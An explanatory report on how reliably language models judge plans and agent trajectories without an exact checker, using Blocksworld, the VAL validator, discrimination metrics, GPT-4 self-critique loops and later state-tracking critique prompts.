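# How well language models judge plans and agent runs without an external checker

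## Plans, trajectories and the two ways a critic can be wrong

Large language models write plans and carry out tasks, and developers now also ask them to check such work. A developer might show a model a plan and ask whether it will succeed, or show it the record of a run by an agent (a program in which a language model operates websites, files or other software) and ask whether the agent did what the user wanted. A model in this role is a critic, though many papers call it a judge or a verifier.

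People use critics' verdicts to score agents, to decide whether an agent handled a case well, and to choose the runs on which they train new models. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) points out that a bad critic discards good examples or lets failed ones into the training data.

Some problems don't need a critic because an ordinary program can check exactly whether a solution is correct. Blocksworld, a toy problem that AI researchers have used for decades, is one of these, and it is small enough to illustrate every term with a concrete example.

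### A problem with three blocks

A single hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time. This instance has three blocks, with C on A and both A and B on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

A state is a full list of what is true at one moment. At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, B and C are clear (nothing sits on them), and the hand is empty. An action turns one state into another. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the hand can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Blocksworld has four actions. The table restates the plain-English rules that *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) gives to language models.

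| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |

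A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. This one is valid:

1. Unstack C from A. The hand now holds C, and A is clear.
2. Put down C. All three blocks stand on the table and the hand is empty.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C. Half of the goal now holds.
5. Pick up A, which has been clear since the first step.
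6. Stack A on B. Both halves of the goal hold.

With C out of the way after step 2, the hand has to move B before putting A on it. The goal asks for A on B, but if the hand puts A there first, it cannot pick B up without taking A off again. In the early 1970s this same arrangement exposed a weakness in planning programs that tried to finish one part of a goal before starting on the next.

### What a validator does

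A validator is a program that does this bookkeeping. It takes the rules, the initial state, the goal and a plan. Starting from the initial state, it checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and does the same for each following action. If a precondition fails, the plan is invalid. If every action's preconditions hold, the validator checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

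The usual validator is VAL, which reads problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for states, actions and goals. VAL began in an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). It can also produce a step-by-step account of a plan and advice on repairing a flawed one. The advice lists the conditions the plan still has to achieve, but not the actions that would achieve them.

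Two flawed versions of the six-step plan show the kinds of error a critic must catch. The first omits step 2, so the hand still holds C when it has to pick up B. The precondition "the hand is empty" fails, and the plan cannot run. The second takes a shortcut: unstack C, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B. All four actions are legal, but B is still on the table, so the plan runs and misses the goal. Neither plan looks odd on a quick reading. VAL rejects both every time, whereas language models acting as critics have done badly on Blocksworld.

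A validator's verdict is exact only for the problem as written. If the written rules omit a real constraint, the validator will certify a plan that breaks it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to specify and check what agents do, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) identify the bottleneck as turning what people want into formal rules that keep the meaning.

### Why most everyday work has no validator

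Nobody publishes the preconditions and effects of every button on a shop's website. Much of the relevant state is on remote machines and changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Dong, Ma and colleagues explain in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) that the same action on a web page can have different consequences depending on the login, the session's history and what other services have changed. Many goals can also be achieved in several legitimate ways.

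Benchmark builders get around this by writing a separate checking script for each task, which might look at the address of the final page, a database record or the contents of a file. This works when a task has one right outcome. Lù and colleagues give the examples of a spreadsheet whose records may come in different orders and a logo that fulfils the request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. A script that checks for one particular result will reject good work in such cases. It can also accept bad work, because an agent may break a constraint along the way and still reach an end state that looks correct.

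Some office tasks are also hard to check with a script. In the diagram editor Draw.io, a program can confirm that two boxes and a connector exist, but *OpenComputer* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish from the application's data alone that the connector joins those boxes as intended. A person or a model has to look at the picture. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and phones, uses manual verification when no fixed checker can represent all the acceptable outcomes.

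*Fara-1.5* (2026), a project that trains computer-use agents, combines a database check with a language model's judgment for some tasks. The researchers built synthetic websites whose databases they control. When a task should change something, they compare the database before and after the run to get an exact list of changes. A language model then judges whether the run made all the requested changes and no others. On live websites, where no such list is available, a group of language models scores the whole run.

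Trip planning is similar. A program can check that one train arrives before the next one leaves and that the hotel bills stay within the budget. But someone has to write further rules before it can check that the third day is not too tiring or that everyone in the family will tolerate the museum. Howey and colleagues, writing about space operations two decades ago, noted that some goals are too political, ambiguous or changeable for any planning language to express. They add that a validator can still test whether a plan is executable if the language can express the essentials. Partial checks are therefore still worth running when no complete validator exists.

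### Judging before the run and judging after it

A critic that reads a plan before execution has only the plan and whatever description of the world comes with it. It must infer the effect of each action itself, and one early mistake can invalidate everything after it. But rejecting a plan at this stage only requires revising it, because nothing irreversible has happened.

After an agent has run, a critic can read its trajectory. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) and *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) define a trajectory in almost the same way, as a task, a series of steps and a final answer, where each step holds the agent's reasoning, its action and the observation that came back. The observations matter most here because the critic can read a booking form's confirmation or error message instead of guessing from a plan whether the form will accept a date.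 However, the critic can no longer prevent harm from that run. Some systems check each action just before the agent takes it, which can stop a bad step, but Dantas and colleagues observe that such a check cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated.

Evidence can be hard to find even when it is on record. One recording in *AgentHorizon* covers 115 steps in two graphics programs. The instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, but early on a pentagon appears instead. The recolouring and export then go exactly as requested, so the task looks complete. Only a critic that checks the shape against the instruction will notice the error. Some records omit the decisive screenshot or tool response, so a critic cannot settle the verdict however carefully it reads them.

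### Counting the errors

A critic can approve work that is flawed, which is a false acceptance, or reject work that is correct, which is a false rejection. The catch rate is the share of flawed items that the critic rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct items that it rejects. Discrimination is the first minus the second:

discrimination = catch rate − false rejection rate

Take 100 invented plans, of which VAL finds 40 flawed and 60 correct, and hand them to four imaginary critics.

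| Critic | False acceptances (of 40 flawed plans) | False rejections (of 60 correct plans) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 12 | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| Suspicious | 4 | 42 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 60 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Approves everything | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A critic that rejects every plan catches every flaw, but it is useless because its verdict doesn't depend on the plan. Its catch rate and false rejection rate are both 100%, so subtracting the second from the first gives a score of zero. A critic that rejects half the plans by coin toss also scores zero on average, because both rates are 50%. Comparing catch rates alone would rank the suspicious critic above the careful one, and the critic that rejects everything above both.

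Statisticians know this measure as Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show what it means for someone who uses a critic to compare two agents. If a share x of an agent's runs are failures, the critic will reject a share

y = catch rate × x + false rejection rate × (1 − x)

of them. The difference that the critic reports between two agents is therefore the true difference multiplied by the discrimination. Suppose one agent fails on 30% of its runs and another on 50%. The careful critic would reject 36.5% and 47.5%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 11. With zero discrimination the gap disappears, and all agents look equally good or equally bad.

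Many papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct items approved. Doubling it and subtracting 100% gives the discrimination, so the careful critic's balanced accuracy of 77.5% corresponds to its 55 points. A critic that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Mohammadi and Ghafouri use a stricter measure, paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the clean run the experimenter made it from, so a critic gets no credit for just being harsher on certain kinds of task.

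Plain accuracy is a poorer guide because it depends on the share of flawed items in the test. If only 5 plans in 100 were flawed, the critic that approves everything would be right 95% of the time. Discrimination doesn't depend on that share, so it doesn't show how far to trust a single rejection. If the careful critic judges 1,000 plans, 40 of them flawed, it still catches 30 but also rejects 192 correct plans, so fewer than one in seven of its rejections is deserved. Discrimination also gives a point of catch rate the same weight as a point of false rejections, although approving a wrong drug dose is a more serious mistake than sending back a good spreadsheet.

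### The trouble with "false positive"

In research on critics, "false positive" can mean either of two opposite errors. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) treat "this plan is valid" as the positive result, so a false positive is a flawed plan that the critic approved. Mohammadi treats a flag as the positive result, so a false positive is a clean run that the critic rejected. Both usages are normal in their own fields, but a "false positive rate of 20%" means that the critic approves a fifth of the bad work under the first definition and rejects a fifth of the good work under the second.

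Discrimination is the same under either convention. With "valid" as the positive result, the careful critic approves 80% of the correct plans and 25% of the flawed ones, again a difference of 55 points. But the false positive and false negative rates swap when the convention changes, so this report gives all later results as false acceptances and false rejections, whatever the original papers called them.

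The obvious remedy for a critic that approves too much is to tell it to expect errors, look for them, or refuse approval by default. Does such wording help the critic tell good work from bad, or does it only make it reject more of both?

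## How often language models misjudge Blocksworld plans

To tell whether a skeptical prompt improves a critic, we need to know how an ordinary critic performs. Two studies from Arizona State University measured this on Blocksworld, where VAL can check every verdict. Valmeekam and colleagues published the first in 2023, and Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) extended the work to three more puzzles in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. Both studies used GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, to write the plans and to judge them. Far better models have since replaced it, so its error rates are out of date. But the way its errors built up when the critic decided when to stop is not specific to GPT-4, and is easy to misread.

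### A planner and a critic in a loop

In the 2023 experiment, one instance of GPT-4, the planner, wrote a plan and another, the critic, judged it. The planner received the rules of Blocksworld, one solved example and a new problem. The critic received the rules, the problem and the proposed plan, but no examples of good or bad verdicts. If the critic approved the plan, the loop stopped and that plan became the system's answer. If it rejected the plan, the planner received the critic's comments and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers also ran the planner alone and the same loop with VAL as the judge.

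| System | Problems solved | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, one attempt | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Planner with GPT-4 as critic | 55 of 100 | 3.48 |
| Planner with VAL | 88 of 100 | 4.18 |

The GPT-4 critic raised the number of problems solved by 15, and VAL raised it by 48. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts may account for some of the 15. But extra attempts don't help by themselves. A critic that stopped the loop at random would submit an arbitrary attempt, which would be valid about 40% of the time if later plans were no better than first ones. So either the critic could tell good plans from bad to some degree, or its comments improved the later plans.

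VAL then checked the 100 final plans and found 55 valid and 45 invalid. The critic had accepted 54 of the valid plans, but also 38 of the invalid ones. Its false rejection rate was 1.8% and its catch rate was 15.6%, so its discrimination was about 14 points.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Stechly and colleagues print a complete run of this kind. It starts with four blocks, with orange on yellow, yellow on red, and blue alone on the table. The goal is a tower of yellow, blue, red and orange, from top to bottom. The first plan breaks a rule at its ninth step, which picks up the red block while the blue one is on it. The critic rejects the plan, but for the false reason that the blue block is on the yellow one. The second plan stacks the orange block on the red one, which is already covered, and the critic catches the mistake. Every action in the third plan is legal, but the final tower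 is yellow, orange, blue and red, from top to bottom, which meets only one of the three goal conditions. The critic approves this plan, and the loop ends.

Valmeekam and colleagues also varied how much detail VAL gave the planner after a failure. With only the verdict, the planner solved 37 of 50 problems (74%). It solved 43 (86%) when VAL also reported the first error, and 43 when VAL listed all the errors. They concluded that the detail of the feedback made little difference. The gap of six problems could be due to chance, so the test was too small to show whether more detail helps.

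### Why 38 of 45 is not the critic's error rate

GPT-4 approved 84% of the 45 invalid plans on which the loop ended, not 84% of all the invalid plans it saw. The loop normally ended because the critic approved a plan. When the critic correctly rejected a plan in round 2, the planner replaced that plan, and the rejection was not counted. The critic approved 92 of the 100 final plans. The other eight came from runs that used up all their rounds, and a correct rejection could appear in the results only in those runs.

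The published averages allow a rough correction. One hundred problems at an average of 3.48 rounds each make about 348 plans. At least 55 were valid, so at most 293 were invalid, and the critic approved 38 of the invalid ones. It therefore accepted at least 13% of the invalid plans. The rate was somewhat higher if the critic also rejected some valid plans in early rounds, but nothing in the data suggests it was as high as 84%.

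An error rate of this size still does great damage in a loop. Suppose the critic approves a share *a* of invalid plans, the planner produces nothing but invalid plans for a certain problem, and each verdict is independent of the others. The chance that the critic rejects all of *k* attempts is (1 − a)^k, so the chance that it approves at least one is

1 − (1 − a)^k

Stechly and colleagues later measured a false acceptance rate of 18.55% for GPT-4 on Blocksworld. At that rate, the formula gives 1 − 0.8145^15, or about 95%, for 15 rounds. The table compares GPT-4 with two better critics.

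| Attempts | Critic approves 18.55% of invalid plans | Critic approves 5% | Critic approves 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 46% | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 64% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 87% | 40% | 10% |
| 15 | 95% | 54% | 14% |

To keep the risk of approving an invalid plan under 5% across 15 attempts, a critic could approve no more than about one invalid plan in 300. The same formula can estimate a critic's approval rate from the share of runs in which it approved an invalid plan. If all 45 failed problems in the 2023 study had produced only invalid plans, a share of 84% would mean that the critic approved about 12% of them. This is close to the 13% estimated from the count of plans, although both estimates are crude.

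Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied systems that generate many answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each judged correct by at least six of eight language models. A planner that repeats a convincing error will keep getting the same wrong verdict from the critic. In the extreme case, a critic would accept every bad plan on 18.55% of the problems and none on the rest, so the risk of accepting a bad plan would stay at 18.55% however many rounds it ran. The risk in real loops falls between this and the 95%.

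Problem difficulty makes this worse, because easy problems leave the loop early with valid plans and the later rounds consist mostly of problems the planner can't solve. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the same effect in programming. They had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a limited set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set to find the bad programs that had passed. Allowing more attempts raised the share of accepted programs that were bad. When the researchers applied a penalty for each bad program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When the penalty for a bad program exceeded the benefit of a good one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

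Iyengar derives the limit that such a loop approaches on a single problem. Let the planner be right with probability *p*, and let the critic approve valid plans with probability *t* and invalid ones with probability *a*. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the submitted plan is correct is

tp / (tp + a(1 − p))

Stechly and colleagues report rates of *t* = 84.5% and *a* = 18.55% for GPT-4 on Blocksworld. At those rates, a problem that the planner solves 90% of the time ends with a valid plan 98% of the time. The limit is 75% for a problem it solves 40% of the time, and 19% for one it solves 5% of the time, where about four out of five approvals would be wrong. Allowing more attempts makes an approval more likely without making the approved plan more likely to be valid.

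### Four puzzles and a perfect checker

Stechly and colleagues tested which part of the loop accounted for its results. They gave GPT-4 100 problems from each of four puzzles whose solutions an ordinary program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. The other two puzzles were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem under disguised names. Both sets of problems came from *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models.

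The table shows the share of problems solved. In the last two columns, the planner received the same prompt repeatedly, with no feedback or record of earlier attempts, until the exact checker approved an answer or the attempts ran out.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 critic | Exact checker, reporting the first error | Same prompt, up to 15 times | Same prompt, up to 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
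| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

The 40% and 55% for Blocksworld match the 2023 results, but the later paper builds on those results, so it doesn't independently confirm them. In the other three puzzles, the system did worse with the critic than with its first guess alone. An exact checker can't cause this, because it accepts a correct first answer and the process stops. A critic that rejects a correct answer makes the planner try again, and the planner may never return to a correct one.

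Repeating the prompt without feedback kept most of the benefit of the full system, as long as VAL checked the answers. In Blocksworld, feedback from VAL on the first error raised the score by 47 points over a single attempt, while repetition without feedback raised it by 28 points within 15 attempts and 32 within 25. In the other puzzles, 25 attempts without feedback did better than any version with feedback. Repetition without a checker gave almost no benefit. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers, the Blocksworld score was 42%. The planner could often produce a valid plan if it tried enough times, but it lacked a reliable way to recognise one.

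In planning, accurate feedback about the first broken step seems to help. In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, the planner solved 60% of the problems when told only that a plan was wrong, 87% when VAL reported the first error and 83% when VAL reported every error. A gap of 27 points on 100 problems is too large to put down to chance, and the smaller 2023 test found a difference in the same direction. These results contradict the conclusion, which Stechly and colleagues share with the 2023 paper, that the amount of detail in the feedback makes very little difference. The conclusion does fit graph colouring and the Game of 24, where results differed by only a few points between levels of feedback.

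The blind attempts also show that the problems varied widely in difficulty. If GPT-4 had had a 40% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. The actual figure was 68%. Roughly a third of the problems were nearly impossible for GPT-4, at least without feedback, so a critic had only invalid plans to approve on those. By the formula above, a critic with a false acceptance rate of 18.55% would approve a bad plan on about 30 of those 32 problems, which would account for most of the 38 false acceptances in 2023.

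### The critic's error rates on prepared answers

Running the critic in a loop distorts its error rates, so Stechly and colleagues also tested it on prepared sets of answers. For each Blocksworld problem they used five plans: one that was correct, one with an illegal action, one that was legal but missed the goal, one that was random, and one written by GPT-4. They built similar sets for the other puzzles, and used an exact checker to determine the correct verdicts for all the sets.

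| Puzzle | Invalid answers accepted | Valid answers rejected | Accuracy as published | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 87.0% | 69 points |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 72.4% | −2 points |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.55%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 71.8% | 66 points |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 79.6% | 2 points |

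In the Blocksworld row, the published accuracy does not match the error counts. If the critic made 64 + 24 = 88 errors on 500 plans, it was right on 412, or 82.4%. The published accuracy of 71.8% corresponds to 359 correct verdicts, 53 fewer. Both the 2024 and the 2025 version contain this mismatch. The appendix breaks the results down by type of plan and shows that the critic correctly accepted exactly 53 of the 55 valid plans GPT-4 had written. The published accuracy probably leaves out those 53 verdicts. The appendix results for two reworded Blocksworld prompts also give a lower accuracy than the error counts imply.

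The count of 64 false acceptances is also doubtful, because the same breakdown by type adds up to only 49. Using 49 would lower the false acceptance rate from 18.55% to 14.2% and raise the accuracy to 85.4%. At 14.2%, the chance of approving a bad plan within 15 independent rounds would be about 90% instead of 95%. The count of false rejections is 24 in both the total and the breakdown. With either count of false acceptances, GPT-4 could tell many valid plans from invalid ones when it judged each only once. But the 71.8% figure is almost certainly wrong and understates how well the critic performed.

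The critic's measured error rate also depends heavily on which plans it is given. It rejected all 100 random plans and 98 of the 100 that missed the goal, but it accepted 30 of the 100 that contained an illegal action. Of the 45 invalid plans that GPT-4 had written, it accepted 17, or 38%. A loop has to judge plans of this last kind, and on them the critic's rate of accepting invalid plans was at least twice the pooled rate. However, the GPT-4 group had 55 valid and 45 invalid plans, the same split as the final plans of the 2023 loop, whereas only 40% of GPT-4's first attempts were valid. If the researchers drew these plans from the loop's final output, the critic had already approved most of them once, and 38% is too high for the same reason that 84% was.

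The critic often rejected bad plans for the wrong reasons. Stechly and colleagues asked it to name the first illegal action and its unmet preconditions, or the parts of the goal that the plan missed. It rejected 98 plans whose flaw was a missed goal, and recognised that flaw in 12 of them. It rejected 70 plans that contained an illegal action, and gave the right action and preconditions for 8 of them. The test was strict, but it shows that a critic can reject many bad plans without identifying their flaws. A planner that follows such feedback may change parts of a plan that were already correct.

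### Mystery Blocksworld and the critic that rejects too much

In Mystery Blocksworld the rules of Blocksworld stay the same but the words change. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", stacking becomes "overcome" and unstacking becomes "feast". The facts have new names too. A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", holding a block is "pain", and one block sits on another if it "craves" it. The valid six-step plan for the three-block problem then reads:

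1. Feast C from A.
2. Succumb C.
3. Attack B.
4. Overcome B from C.
5. Attack A.
6. Overcome A from B.

The prompt states every precondition and effect in the new vocabulary, so it contains all the information needed to check a plan. VAL reaches the same verdict on both versions because it only matches symbols. GPT-4 rejected 24 of 155 valid plans on ordinary Blocksworld, but 100 of 103 on the reworded version. According to Stechly and colleagues, it misstated which preconditions held. Its competence on the ordinary version seems to have depended partly on familiar words.

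GPT-4 barely distinguished valid plans from invalid ones, although its accuracy looks respectable beside its results on the other puzzles. It judged 398 of the 500 plans correctly (79.6%), but 397 were invalid, so a critic that rejected every plan would have got only one fewer right. GPT-4 approved five plans, three of them valid. Its catch rate was 99.5% and its false rejection rate 97.1%, for a discrimination of about 2 points. In graph colouring, its accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

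The 2023 critic had the opposite problem, approving nearly all of the loop's final plans. Its accuracy on those plans was 61%, well below the 79.6% on Mystery Blocksworld, but its discrimination was 14 points, compared with 2 on Mystery Blocksworld. The comparison is still unfair to the 2023 critic, because the loop had removed most of its correct rejections before the count.

A critic that approves too many plans ends the loop early and returns a bad plan as finished, with no sign of a problem. A critic that rejects too many uses up all the rounds and discards good plans, which is how the score on Mystery Blocksworld fell from 4% to 0%. Whoever runs the loop can at least see this second failure, because the loop ends without an approved plan. But a more skeptical prompt would not help with it. The Mystery critic had already caught 395 of 397 invalid plans, so a stricter one could have caught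 at most two more.

### Different prompts, similar discrimination

Stechly and colleagues tried two other prompts on the same prepared plans. One made the critic give its reasons before the verdict instead of after, and the other told it to think step by step first. The results for ordinary Blocksworld are directly relevant to whether a stricter critic is a better one.

| Prompt | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected | Discrimination |
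|---|---|---|---|
| Original, verdict first | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) | 66 points |
| Reasons before the verdict | 76 of 345 (22%) | 13 of 155 (8%) | 70 points |
| Step-by-step thinking | 26 of 345 (8%) | 37 of 155 (24%) | 69 points |

Prompting the critic to think step by step removed more than half of its false acceptances. But it also raised the number of valid plans the critic rejected from 24 to 37, and its ability to tell valid plans from invalid ones barely changed. In the full loop, the system solved 53% of the problems with this prompt and 55% with the original. None of these prompts told the critic to be suspicious, but they changed how strict it was, much as such an instruction might.

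Thinking step by step did improve the critic's judgment on other tasks. On the Game of 24, false acceptances fell from 10.4% to 0.2% and false rejections from 20.7% to 4.3%. The loop solved 32% of problems, up from 3% and not far from the 38% it solved with an exact checker. On Mystery Blocksworld, the critic's discrimination rose from 2 to 24 points, although it still rejected 75 of the 103 valid plans. Checking a plan requires an accurate record of every block through every move, while checking a sum takes only a few short operations. A critic given only a general request to think has not been told to keep that record. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that included this instruction and raised a later model's Blocksworld score from 49.8% to 89.3% without a validator.

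## Instructing the critic to track the state after every action

A program can check a plan in a single pass, so the work grows only with the length of the plan and the number of facts in a state. Finding a plan is much harder in general, and no known method stays fast as the problems grow. This difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that a language model too weak to write valid plans could still recognise one.

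In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reject this inference. They argue that a language model retrieves something roughly like what it saw in training, and that how hard a task is for a program has no bearing on how well retrieval works. Unless a model has also trained on "corrections data", they see no reason to expect its criticisms to be even approximately relevant. They also point out that a model takes a fixed amount of time to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so it does no extra work on a one-word verdict when the question is hard. In a footnote, they address the objection that the model could reason in writing first, answering that this changes the nature of the prompt.

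Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, changed the prompt to tell the critic to track the state after every action. They accept that models have generally done badly at correcting their own reasoning, but they think planning is a special case because the problem supplies the rules. A critic can apply these rules mechanically, going through the plan one action at a time.

### The procedure

As in the GPT-4 studies, the same model writes the plan and judges it, and the loop stops when the critic approves. The planner is given the rules, solved examples (16 in most experiments) and the problem. After a rejection, it is also given all its earlier plans and the criticisms of them. Bohnet and colleagues allowed ten revisions and used VAL only to score the last plan.

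The critic's prompt contains the rules in PDDL, the problem, the plan and three instructions for each action:

1. Take the action and its preconditions from the rules.
2. Check whether the preconditions hold.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The prompt also instructs the critic not to omit any steps and to finish with one of three fixed verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. It does not tell the critic to expect errors.

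A flawed plan for the three-block problem illustrates how a critic can track the state after every action. C starts on A, with A and B on the table, and the goal is A on B and B on C. The plan moves C off A, then puts A on B while B is still on the table.

| Step | Do the preconditions hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | Yes: C is on A and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table and clear |
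| 2. Put down C | Yes: the hand holds C | A, B and C are on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up A | Yes: A is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds A; B and C are on the table and clear |
| 4. Stack A on B | Yes: the hand holds A; B is clear | A is on B; B and C are on the table; A and C are clear, B is not; the hand is empty |
| 5. Pick up B | No: B is on the table and the hand is empty, but B is not clear | The check stops here |
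| 6. Stack B on C | Not reached | |

Each row depends only on the rules and the row above it, so the critic never has to consider the whole plan at once. But an error in the written state can make later checks wrong. Suppose the critic forgets at step 4 that B is no longer clear. Step 5 then passes, and so does step 6, because the hand seems to hold B and C is clear. The final state appears to have A on B and B on C, which is the goal, so the critic approves a plan it should have rejected.

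The critic does make such mistakes. Bohnet and colleagues print a run on a five-block problem in which the critic correctly rejects a plan because it picks up block 2 while block 3 is on top of it, but wrongly adds that block 2 is not on the table, although step 4 had put it there. Later it correctly approves an eight-step plan for the same problem. From step 6 onwards, however, its written state lists block 3 as both clear and not clear, and no longer includes the fact that block 2 is on block 5. The goal requires that fact, and the critic still cites it in its conclusion. So the written state helps the model reach a verdict, but the verdict doesn't strictly follow from it.

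### Results with models from October 2024

Most of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all the models date from October 2024. The tests covered Blocksworld with three to five or three to seven blocks; Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages; and Mini-Grid, in which a robot finds its way through rooms with keys. The last column shows the share of a perfect checker's improvement that the model achieved by checking its own plans.

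| Problems | Planner alone | With self-critique | With a validator | Share of the validator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |
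| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |

The GPT-4 critic of 2023 had achieved 15 of the 48 points that VAL added, or 31%. The new critic achieved a larger share of the available gain on every set except the hard version of Mini-Grid. In all three families with an easier and a harder set, its share was smaller on the harder one.

The most surprising result is on Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had rejected nearly every valid plan but the new critic came within about two points of the validator, inside the margin of error. Low scores on this set now came mostly from the planner's errors. Bohnet and colleagues describe their disguised problems as similar to the original ones, so the two results may not be exactly comparable. Still, a critic that relied on familiar words could hardly have done this well.

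Scores rose further when the researchers ran the critique five times on each plan and took the majority verdict. On Blocksworld with three to five blocks, the score rose from 85.5% to 89.3%, close to the validator's 91.5%. On a separate set of 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, it rose from 79.7% to 84.6%, while the number of model calls increased from 6,300 to 14,000.

Two votes did as well as five on those problems, at 84.5%. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two votes a plan needed both critiques to approve it. This strictness suits a loop, where a false acceptance ends the run. But voting can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

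To test whether the better model or the better prompt made the difference, Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the critique templates that Stechly and colleagues had used for GPT-4, and gave the planner only one solved example.

| Format of the problem | Critique template | Planner alone | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Basic | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Plain English | With step-by-step thinking | 20.3% | 29.7% |
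| PDDL | Basic | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | With step-by-step thinking | 39.2% | 65.0% |

With the basic template, the newer model gained at most seven points from criticising itself, less than GPT-4 had, so a better model alone was not enough. Asking for step-by-step thinking made a large difference. So did using the formal notation, PDDL, although the planner also started from a much higher score there. The gains on plans written in ordinary English are likely to be smaller than the headline figures.

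Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on the Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B improved a little on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld, so the instruction doesn't help a model that can't track the state.

The criticisms also seem to have helped the planner write better plans. Self-critique raised the score on all nine further kinds of problem, by between 3 and 96 points. Each kind had 21 instances, and the planner was given one solved example. In Satellite, where the task is to point instruments and take images, the score rose from 4.7% to 91.4%. Eleven independent attempts, each with a 4.7% chance of success, would produce at least one valid plan only 41% of the time, so even a perfect critic could not have reached 91% just by picking out the valid plans. Either the comments or the list of earlier failures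 must have improved the later plans.

### What each part of the instruction contributes

Bohnet and colleagues then cut down the critique prompt in stages and reran the loop on the 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The third prompt lacks both the three steps and the rules, and the fourth also replaces the instruction to verify each action with a general request to verify the plan by chain of thought (reasoning in writing). Each round takes two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique, so the number of rounds is half the number of calls.

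| Critique prompt | First plan valid | Final plan valid | Model calls | Rounds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, no examples | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 | 3.1 |
| Without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 | 2.9 |
| Also without the three steps | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 | 2.1 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 | 1.7 |

Removing the three steps caused the largest drop, about ten points. Telling the critic to verify every action added another six or seven points, even when the prompt didn't explain how. With only the general request left, the loop gained 1.4 points over the first plan, well within the margin of error.

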